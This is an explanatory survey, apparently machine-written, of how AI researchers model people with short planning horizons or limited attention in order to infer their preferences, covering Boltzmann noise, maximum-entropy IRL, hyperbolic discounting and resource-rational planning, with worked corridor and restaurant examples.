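# Human models with a limited planning horizon or limited vision, and their use in inferring preferences and training AI partners

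## Inferring what people want from choices made with limited planning

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Recommendation systems do a simple version of it when they use past clicks to make suggestions. AI researchers also study a more ambitious version, in which a machine observes someone acting over many steps, infers their goal, and then helps. Inference is difficult because a person's actions depend on both what they want and how well they plan how to get it. People look only so far ahead and notice only part of their surroundings, so they often pass up things they would have liked.

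Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate the problem with two law students who fail the same exam. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, and most people would attribute the failure to lack of ability. The other has an exceptional memory and reads fast, so it is fair to suspect that this student didn't much care about passing. Observers draw different conclusions about what the two students wanted because they have different beliefs about what each was able to do. To make the same kind of inference, an AI system needs a model of the person's abilities that it can compute with.

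### States, rewards and planners

Researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some *state* (such as where the person is standing), the person takes an *action*, and a fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and researchers treat that function as the person's preferences. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the person's behaviour.

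Rewards arrive at different times, so comparing two plans requires reducing each plan's rewards to one number. The usual method is to multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and then add up the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

A *planner* is a function that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use it to represent "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, add a description of the world as a second input, so that the same planner can represent how a person would act in a new maze. A perfect planner calculates the value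 of every action through to the end and takes the best one, while a flawed planner might look only three steps ahead. The planner that an AI system assumes a person uses is its *human model*.

### Running the planner backwards

Arora and Doshi (2018) define *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as modelling someone's preferences from their observed behaviour. Critch and Krueger write this as finding preferences p for which B(p) = b, where B is the mapping from preferences to behaviour and b is the behaviour an observer sees. When Ng and Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which fixes B as perfect planning.

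Many different preferences can solve such an equation, and some are more believable than others. A common way to handle this is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible a reward function was before the observer saw anything. To compute the middle term, the observer assumes the person has that reward function, runs the planner forwards, and checks how probable the observed behaviour would be. Doing this for every candidate shifts belief towards the reward functions that make the observed behaviour probable.

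Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, carried out this calculation for a small grid of streets with places to eat. A simulated character, Alice, takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way, and ends up eating donuts. Her path is inefficient whichever food she prefers, because another donut store was slightly closer to where she started. They allowed for the possibility that Alice might discount hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to rewards that are nearly within reach, and might fail to foresee that she would do so. The calculation then left two explanations. Either Alice acts very erratically, or she prefers the café to the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them.

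In another example, a diner chooses donuts twice and the café once. An observer whose model of the diner leaves out temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and went to the café by mistake. Evans and colleagues' model allows for temptation, and from the same three choices it gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, which weakly supports the opposite conclusion.

Inferring preferences with Bayes' rule requires a model of how the person plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write that standard IRL methods assume a person adds up reward over all future steps and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that sum. They object that human foresight is bounded and also varies within one person. They cite experiments in which time pressure made planning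 shallower and the prospect of a large loss stopped people from thinking further along a branch.

A machine that copies a short-sighted person is short-sighted as well, although copying is simpler than learning the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann write that researchers often prefer to learn the reward when the machine has to outperform the human, when it has to work in new surroundings, or when people need to interpret what it learned.

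### A snack to the left, a restaurant to the right

The preferences an observer infers from a choice can depend heavily on which planner the observer assumes. Suppose a person stands in a corridor. Two steps to the left is a snack worth 2, and five steps to the right is a restaurant worth θ, which the observer doesn't know. The person can have only one of them and goes left.

An observer who assumes the person plans fully and does not discount will infer that the person compared 2 with θ and chose the 2, so θ must be below 2. If the observer initially considered every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, this inference lowers their average estimate of θ from 5 to 1.

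Now suppose that the person looks only three steps ahead. This number is the *planning horizon*, h. The snack is within the horizon but the restaurant is beyond it, so the person compares 2 on the left with nothing on the right, and would go left whether θ were 3 or 3,000. Because the observed behaviour has probability 1 for every value of θ, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and the observer's average estimate should still be 5.

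A low discount factor has a different effect from a short horizon, although researchers call both *myopic*. Someone who discounts heavily still takes the restaurant into account. It is three steps further away than the snack, so going left implies that θ × γ³ < 2, or θ < 2/γ³. That puts θ below about 2.7 for γ = 0.9 and below 16 for γ = 0.5. Even with γ = 0.5, a good enough restaurant would have drawn the person to the right, whereas with h = 3 no restaurant would. Shah and colleagues simulated a person with a short horizon on a grid with several rewards, and the simulated agent headed straight for the close ones, "never even realizing the possibility of going to the highest reward".

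The corridor example makes the strong assumption that everything beyond the third step counts for zero. A real person might have a hunch that there is usually food at the far end of a corridor. If that hunch depended at all on how good the restaurant is, the choice would again carry some information about θ.

### Looking too few steps ahead and seeing too little

The economist Herbert Simon described choosers with such limits long before anyone tried to infer their preferences by machine. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) proposed replacing the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts, can rank every outcome and can calculate the best course, with someone whose choices fit the information and computing power that people actually have. In chess, for example, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations.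 In two middle-game positions, Simon instead looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, explored the replies to it, and stopped at a good move without insisting on the best. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He also described a house seller who settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that beats it. This threshold, the seller's "aspiration level", rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't. In 1955 Simon wrote of "limited" rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, he introduced the now standard term, *bounded rationality*, in 1957.

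Simon had separate places in his theory for two limits that are easy to run together. People choose among the options that they "consider" or "perceive", which may be only some of the options open to them. They may also adopt a planning horizon. A chess player can stop calculating at some point and put in an estimate of how good the position is there, much as a firm puts a depreciated value on a machine that will outlast its plan. (That estimate is the corridor walker's hunch about food.)

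*Limited vision* means that a person perceives or attends to only part of the situation, however far ahead they plan. In the corridor, this would be someone who can plan a hundred steps ahead but is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed the restaurant. This person also goes left, and the choice again carries no information about θ. They behave just like the person who plans only three steps ahead, but the two need different help. If someone points out the restaurant, the person with the phone turns round whenever θ is above 2. Pointing it out doesn't help the person who plans only three steps ahead, but moving the restaurant two steps closer would bring it within their horizon, and they would then compare it with the snack.

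Human assistants often judge whether a choice reflects what someone wants or something they overlooked. Critch and Krueger imagine the head of a law firm who has long hoped to win a certain client. The client sends her a long email that ends by asking whether the firm would represent them. She is busy, misses the last line, and replies, "Thanks for the update." Her assistant guesses that she overlooked the ending and asks her to reread it, and she sets up a meeting. An assistant who assumed she had read everything would have concluded that she had lost interest in the client.

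### Acting on the inferred reward

A wrong estimate of θ does harm mainly when someone acts on it, and AI systems that learn preferences go on to act on them. This is why the subject belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with what people want. Suppose that the restaurant is actually worth 8. The person in the corridor loses 6 once by going left. An assistant that assumes full planning mistakes the result of the person's short horizon for a preference, concludes that θ is below 2, and brings the snack every day. It could have fetched the better meal, since it doesn't share that limit.

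A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about what that person values. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly but wrongly infer that this person wants to keep smoking, and a machine that relied on the model to help them would keep supplying cigarettes.

A planning model that accounts for human irrationality can still lead to wrong inferences about what people want if it assumes the wrong bias. In a deliberately silly example, Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes the bias is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system acting on that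 conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could have the pleasure of writing it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems take on harder tasks, from driving cars to planning cities, and work too fast for constant supervision. Models of human cognition also carry a risk. Critch and Krueger call them "dual use" because a system that can identify exactly where a person's attention or foresight fails can also use that information to manipulate the person.

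Researchers disagree about what should replace the perfect planner. Some keep full planning and add noise, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does to approximate biased behaviour. They usually use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely and all mistakes are random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that such a person would need perfect estimates of every action's value, which a bounded mind doesn't have. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, with mixed results. Evans and colleagues and Kim and colleagues write specific human limits into it by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never determine what a person wants, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner. Much of the dispute is about whether modest extra assumptions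 are enough to distinguish a person's limits from their wants, and how much damage a wrong human model does when they aren't. Experiments are needed to test whether models with a short horizon or limited vision predict real people better than noise does, and whether an AI partner or assistant built on them is better to work with.

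## The case for treating mistakes as noise or learning them from data

An observer can allow for human error without any theory of its causes. Some researchers assume that people mostly choose well and make mistakes at random. Others train a neural network on enough behaviour for it to learn how people plan. Both approaches are attractive because nobody has a complete list of the ways people go wrong. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that an observer who works from a list of known biases will draw wrong conclusions if the list omits an important one.

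### Random slips

The usual model of random slips is the Boltzmann model:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here π is the person's policy, and Q(s,a) is the total reward the person would collect by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The *rationality coefficient* β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

With two actions, the person takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two values. Suppose the restaurant in the corridor is worth 3 and the snack 2, so the gap is 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random and reaches the restaurant half the time. The person reaches it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and the percentage approaches 100% as β grows. A bigger gap has the same effect as a bigger β. If the restaurant is worth 8, the gap is 6, and a person with β = 1 walks to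 it more than 99% of the time.

β also controls how much an observer learns from a choice. In the corridor, a single left turn lowered the perfect-planning observer's average estimate of θ from 5 to 1. With β = 1 the estimate falls only to about 1.7, because the person might have slipped. With β = 0.1 it falls to about 4.5.

Researchers have derived the exponential form from quite different assumptions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who satisfices, meaning that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. An observer who knows that amount and assumes nothing else arrives at the Boltzmann model, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses an older derivation from economics, in which the person perceives each option's value with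 a random error and takes whichever option looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices exactly follow the Boltzmann model.

Noise of this kind also helps an observer infer preferences. Someone who never errs reveals which action they like best but not how they rank the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a related result for people who are still learning a task and whose average losses shrink towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only their favourite action in each state. But if their errors follow the Boltzmann model, bad mistakes are rarer than mild ones, and an observer can recover the whole reward function to within a known margin.

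### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The method that made this model popular in AI came from a study of taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what drivers care about from the routes they take. They described each road segment by features such as its speed and number of lanes, and treated a route's reward as a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. Assuming that drivers choose optimally isn't enough to determine the weights, because every route is optimal if all the weights are zero.

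Earlier researchers looked for a model whose predicted routes contain, on average, the same amount of each feature as the real ones. Many probability distributions over routes meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would add a preference that the data didn't support. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

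The method takes little computation. It raises a feature's weight when real drivers use that feature more than the model predicts, and lowers it when they use it less. On a road map, where a turn always leads to the same street, this search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The algorithm also works backwards from the destination, so it never has to list every route. Ziebart and colleagues ran it on a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers. The predicted route overlapped with at least 90% of the real one on 53% of the 7,403 trips they had held back, compared with 43% when they predicted the fastest route.

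Their model applies the exponential to whole routes, whereas the formula at the start of this section applies it to single actions, which can produce different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the first choice evenly, so the lone route gets 50% and the others 25% each. On the taxi data, the action model was slightly worse, at 50%. Many later researchers keep the action formula but use "soft" values, which are higher for actions that leave more good continuations open. On a map like this one, soft values give the same probabilities as the route model.

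The same formula also works for behaviour that doesn't look like a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues showed that an observer needs only the set of options the person chose from and a way to translate each option into something the robot could do. When someone hits a robot's off switch, the options were to press it or to leave it alone. Pressing it translates into the robot doing what it had done so far and then standing still, and leaving it alone into the robot doing what it was about to do. The robot can conclude that the person preferred that it stop. Jeon and colleagues treat spoken instructions, physical shoves and even a row of shoes lined up by the door in the same way.

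The most widespread use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The same two-action formula gives the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B, based on the gap in reward between them. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), this is still the most common way to model human feedback.

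### Choosing β

Researchers often set β to 1 or another fixed number, whatever kind of feedback they use. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β from a person's feedback helps. They told a person what to aim for, collected some feedback, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer rewards they didn't know. In simulated grid worlds with Boltzmann errors, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy.

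Overestimating β turned out to be worse than underestimating it. The true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β if the person never errs, but if they do err, a high β makes it look exponentially less likely, and the observer becomes confident in a wrong answer. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a newer method. With little data, that method did best when the researchers deliberately set β too low.

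Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic mistakes. Fitting β helped when the person had a low discount factor, although an observer who knew the exact bias usually did better. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In a small study with seven real users steering with deliberately slippery controls, the fitted β improved what the system learned from demonstrations. It helped most when the system could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Comparisons can teach more when people are error-prone, because a bad demonstration can take a huge number of uninformative paths, while a comparison has only two possible answers.

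### Hard searches and easy ones

The main objection to the Boltzmann model is that it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how much the options differ in value, not on how hard those values are to work out. In chess, a checkmate in one move and a checkmate at the end of a ten-move combination both win the game. If only winning counts, the model gives a player the same chance of missing either.

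*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze that contains a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when the path to it is easy to find, and settles for the blue one when that path is hard to find. No single value of the noise parameter β can explain both choices, because the best path to the orange star is equally long in both cases.

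There is good evidence that difficulty affects how reliably people choose, at least when they compare options side by side. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) paid participants to choose the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer whose data use they knew. Some pairs were easy because one plan was better on almost every count. Others set a low monthly fee against a high price for data. When the same question came up twice, participants contradicted themselves about 5% of the time on the easiest pairs and more than four times as often on the hardest. The pattern held when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the amount of money at stake. This result counts against the idea that the error rate depends only on the gap in value between the options, although comparing fees isn't the same as looking ahead through a maze.

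Defenders of the noise model can reply by letting β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in one state and careless in another. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for every comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, produced the person's choice. The more likely this is, the lower β is set and the less the choice counts in training.

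Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with one correct answer and one answer typical of a bias, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with any fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, because reducing the weight of every label equally still leaves the wrong ones in the majority. With a separate β for each comparison, the model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

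The improvement is large, but the labels were simulated, and the method worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judging model detected most reliably, and by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The method therefore still depends on some knowledge of psychology, which the judging model supplies. A low β also makes the learner ignore a choice, even though an observer who knew how the bias worked could still learn something from it.

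### Mistakes that repeat

Random slips should cancel out over time, but many human mistakes don't. Suppose the restaurant in the corridor is worth 8, and a person who looks only three steps ahead turns left every day. A Boltzmann model with β of zero or more never makes the worse option more likely than the better one, so an observer using it can explain a long run of left turns only by lowering its estimate of θ. At β = 0.1, a single left turn moved the average estimate from 5 to 4.5. Twenty left turns bring it down to about 1, the same estimate that the observer who assumed perfect planning reached after a single left turn.

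Fitting more parameters doesn't always make the model accurate. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who overlooks some of the objects on the road. Fitting rewards, β, a rate of purely random actions and a discount factor together still didn't reproduce the driver's behavior.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the exponential but apply it to whole policies:

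P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. In effect, the person draws one policy at the start, probably a good one, and sticks to it. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With the ordinary Boltzmann model, an observer who knows that the person just wants to get to work still confidently predicts route B on day five. With the policy version, the observer predicts route A, without needing to know whether the cause is habit, a short horizon or a bad map.

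There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes in a state and a string of random numbers, where each string stands for one policy. The training rewarded policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. They trained a second network to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier actions, using thousands of simulated games played by these policies.

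Laidlaw and Dragan tested the result on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy version did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which copies recorded human play and needs far more human data. The players' goal was known in advance, so the experiment did not test reward inference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve that too, but left it to future work. Their model also requires people to be close to optimal most of the time.

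### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tried the more ambitious option of learning the planner itself. Because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner, they needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

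Their planner was a neural network with a structure that mimics step-by-step planning. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards until it acted like the simulated person. They then froze the network and, for each of 1,000 tasks with unknown rewards, adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the person's. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and rewards together. Without that first step, acting on the inferred rewards achieved only about 3% of the maximum reward.

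They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated person: a perfect planner, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The table shows the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first three columns use the same type of network, and the learned planner is the one trained on known rewards. The last column replaces the network with an exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning.

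| Simulated person | Network, perfect planning assumed | Network, Boltzmann noise assumed | Network, planner learned | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Perfect planner with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Short horizon with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 |

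On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its score. For a person who planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, since the exact calculation did well only when its assumption was roughly right. When the perfect planner's choices became noisy, the exact calculation's score fell to 8.7%.

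The results for the short horizon are also mixed. Without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect planning, and the exact calculation beat both. With noise, the learned planner did best. No real people took part, and training used thousands of complete policies, far more than anyone could collect from one person.

Networks that only predict behaviour have been easier to scale up. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites ToMnet, a 2018 system that learns to model new agents from experience with many others, but notes that such systems don't recover an explicit reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that more data would be enough, because an observer who assumes no limits on the kinds of error people make can't be sure of learning the right ones. Shah and colleagues ended up recommending a planner that is partly learned and partly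 built from existing knowledge of human biases.

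## The case for modelling a short planning horizon

A short planning horizon is one of the easiest human limits to write into a planner by hand, because a single number, h, describes it. But researchers have built h into planners in several ways, and the resulting models predict different behaviour and so lead to different inferences from people's choices.

### Four versions of a short horizon

Researchers often compute a full plan by *value iteration*, which works backwards from the rewards. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, V₀(s) = 0, and then repeats this calculation:

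Qₖ(s,a) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′)]

Vₖ(s) = the highest Qₖ(s,a) over all actions a

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over every possible s′, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. Vₖ(s) is the most reward the person can expect to collect from s within k steps. A perfect planner runs enough rounds to find the best plan, while a person with horizon h stops after h rounds and takes the action with the highest Qₕ.

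In the corridor, with no discounting, the first round gives the spot next to the restaurant a value of θ and the spot next to the snack a value of 2. Each further round extends those values one step outwards. After three rounds, θ has reached only the spots within three steps of the restaurant. The person is two steps further away, so the right-hand side still has a value of zero. θ affects the choice only after five rounds.

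Another version runs the calculation to the end but lowers γ. Suppose θ = 10 and γ = 0.5. The snack is worth 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and the restaurant 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.3125, so the person goes left, just as someone with h = 3 would. But if the restaurant were good enough, only the discounter would turn right.

The two also react differently to distance. If the snack and the restaurant both move two steps further away, their discounted values shrink in the same proportion, to 0.125 and about 0.08, so the discounter still goes left. The person with h = 3 can no longer foresee either one, so they have no reason to prefer one direction.

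Some planning programs convert a discount factor, γ, into a planning horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) reports that they usually set the horizon to 1/(1 − γ), which gives ten steps for γ = 0.9 and two for γ = 0.5. The conversion is approximate. If the same reward arrives at every step, a planner with γ = 0.9 still puts about 35% of the total weight on rewards after the tenth step, while a ten-step planner puts none there.

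A less strict version of the short-horizon model replaces the starting value of zero with an estimate, V₀(s) = v̂(s). Simon's chess player makes such an estimate when they stop calculating and judge how good the position looks. In the corridor, the person looks three steps to the right and guesses what lies beyond. If the guess is always 1 they go left, and if it is always 3 they go right, whatever θ is. If the guess is 0.3θ, perhaps because better kitchens smell better from a distance, they turn right once θ passes about 6.7. An observer who sees them turn left can then infer that θ is below about 6.7, but only if the observer knows how the person guesses.

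A person may plan h steps ahead, take only the first step, and then plan again. Suppose a street leads past a donut store, three steps away and worth 4, to a café that is five steps away and worth 7. A person with h = 3 sets off for the donuts, because the café is beyond the planning horizon. Two steps later the café is three steps away, so the person walks past the donut store and eats at the café. Without replanning, the same person would have stopped for donuts. An observer can explain this change of course without assuming that the person's preferences changed.

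### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, the best-known attempt to infer preferences from flawed planning, Evans and colleagues modelled a different kind of short-sightedness. They divided the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55. Thirty days earlier, the payments count as about 3.2 and 3.4. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger payment but takes the smaller one when it becomes available. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the ratio between the payments' discounted values stays the same as they approach.

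On the street with the donut store and the café, the different kinds of myopia lead to different meals:

| Planner | Values at the start | Values one step from the donuts | Eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning, no discounting | donuts 4, café 7 | donuts 4, café 7 | café |
| Constant discount factor, γ = 0.5 | donuts 0.5, café 0.22 | donuts 2, café 0.88 | donuts |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 | donuts 1, café 1.17 | donuts 2, café 1.75 | donuts |
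| Horizon of three steps, with replanning | donuts 4, café out of range | donuts 4, café 7 | café |

The hyperbolic discounter and the person with the three-step horizon both change their minds, but in opposite directions. An observer who modelled either person as the other would infer the wrong preference or have to explain the behaviour as noise.

Evans and colleagues call the hyperbolic discounter in the table *Naive* because it assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up with donuts, is Naive. They contrast her with Beth, a *Sophisticated* discounter who has similar tastes but knows that she would give in if she passed the donut store, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids it. If there were no such route, and she expected to give in on the way, she would go straight to the nearest donuts.

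Their calculation also allows for false beliefs, because ignorance can look like self-control. If a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café, and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In another experiment, people saw no earlier trips and weren't told that the character knew the area. The 31 people who saw Alice and the 40 who saw Beth wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also scored temptation lower, because temptation explains the path only for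 a narrow range of tastes. People and the model agreed on the three best explanations, but this isn't a demanding test because there were only four categories to rank.

A third experiment used the diner who chose donuts twice and the café once. Of 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 59%. The human figure had a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. Still, people clearly weren't just counting meals, or nearly all of them would have said donuts. None of the experiments could show whether the model correctly infers what someone really wants, because the diners were invented and the model was judged against other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues themselves called for better standards.

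### Ignoring later rewards or later discoveries

Alice and Beth can think as far ahead as they like, but they go wrong in how they weigh what they foresee. Evans and Stuhlmüller also worked on limits to the planning itself. The Future of Life Institute's page *AI Researcher Owain Evans* lists a workshop paper from autumn 2015, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017) covered the subject at length in an online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. The book distinguishes biases from bounds. Giving in to temptation is a bias, because a simple program could easily avoid it. A bound is a shortage of time or memory, which makes any planner fail once the problem is big enough.

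The book describes two bounded planners. One, the *reward-myopic* agent, acts as if time will run out in C_g steps, and replans at each step. This is the replanning walker from the street example, with C_g in place of h. This approach works well when a series of good short-term choices adds up to a good result. It fails on a mountain, where each step is more tiring than the last and the reward is at the summit, because an agent who can't foresee the summit never starts to climb. One remedy is to add artificial rewards along the way that stand in for the long-term benefit.

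Reward-myopic agents also explore too little. In one of the book's examples, a person repeatedly chooses between two machines. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 30% chance it gives champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to them, and an observer wants to know what chocolate is worth to them.

Suppose the person chooses chocolate first. Someone who looks only one turn ahead compares chocolate with the champagne's expected value, 0.3 × 20, so chocolate must be worth at least 6. A full planner would also count the benefit of finding out about the champagne, which they could enjoy on every later turn. That planner chooses chocolate first only if it is worth at least 9.2 with two turns in total, or 16.2 with ten. An observer who wrongly assumes full planning will overestimate how much the person likes chocolate,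 and the error grows with the number of turns.

An *update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but plans as if it will stop learning from what it sees after C_m steps, although it will keep learning. The book illustrates this with a visitor who is looking for a restaurant in a foreign city and can judge a place only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. The visitor knows that restaurant A is worth 3. Of two neighbouring restaurants further away, D and E, one is worth 5 and the other 0, but the visitor doesn't know which.

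A full planner walks to D and E, looks inside, and eats at the good one. An update-myopic visitor with a small C_m expects to still be unable to tell them apart after arriving. Each is then worth 2.5 on average, which is less than 3, so the visitor may settle for A. An observer who assumes full planning could conclude that the visitor hates walking, when the visitor actually failed to foresee that looking through the window would show which one was good.

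This blind spot does little harm with the two machines, because the agent can try either one at any time and, even with C_m = 1, takes into account what it will learn from the next try. Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, found that a partly myopic model of this kind best described how people chose in a similar task.

### When a short horizon is sensible

Planning takes effort, which is one reason to expect some pattern in how far ahead people look. If a short horizon were just a defect, there would be no particular reason to expect one person to look three steps ahead and another ten. In the corridor, someone who traces every sequence of left and right steps has 8 sequences to consider when looking three steps ahead and 32 when looking five. A computer can save work by storing the value of each spot and reusing it. That helps less when the person is also learning,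 because the computer then has to evaluate the same spot for every state of knowledge the person might be in.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) builds a general theory of the mind on this trade-off. The *resource-rational* procedure is the one, among all those a brain could run, with the highest expected value after subtracting an expected penalty for the time and effort it uses. In planning, the best horizon is the one where the penalty for another step of lookahead would exceed the value that step is expected to add.

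Suppose that thinking through each sequence lowers the total reward by 0.05, so looking three steps ahead lowers it by 0.4 and looking five steps ahead lowers it by 1.6. Suppose also that one corridor in ten has a restaurant worth 8, while the rest have only the snack. Looking five steps ahead instead of three gains 6 one time in ten, or 0.6 on average, but lowers the reward by an extra 1.2. It is therefore sensible to look three steps ahead in every corridor, including the one with the restaurant.

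Even sensible planning doesn't guarantee that a choice reveals a preference. The person who goes left in that corridor has planned about as carefully as they should have, and would still rather have eaten at the restaurant. If the theory is right, however, an observer can use it to predict the planning horizon, because people should look further ahead when more is at stake or when thinking is easier.

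The theory is hard to refute because a researcher who can choose the cost freely can justify almost any horizon after the fact. At a cost of 0.01 per sequence, for example, looking further ahead would have been worth it. The theory makes predictions only if the cost is measured separately or held fixed across tasks. Lieder and Griffiths themselves don't expect people's mental shortcuts to be perfectly resource-rational.

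### How long plans go wrong

A long horizon wouldn't always be better even if planning took no effort. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor used to judge a plan, γ_eval, from the discount factor used to make it, γ. If a planner knows exactly how the world works, setting γ below γ_eval can only make its plans worse. But most planners have to estimate how the world works from limited experience, and then a lower γ can produce better plans, even when judged by γ_eval.

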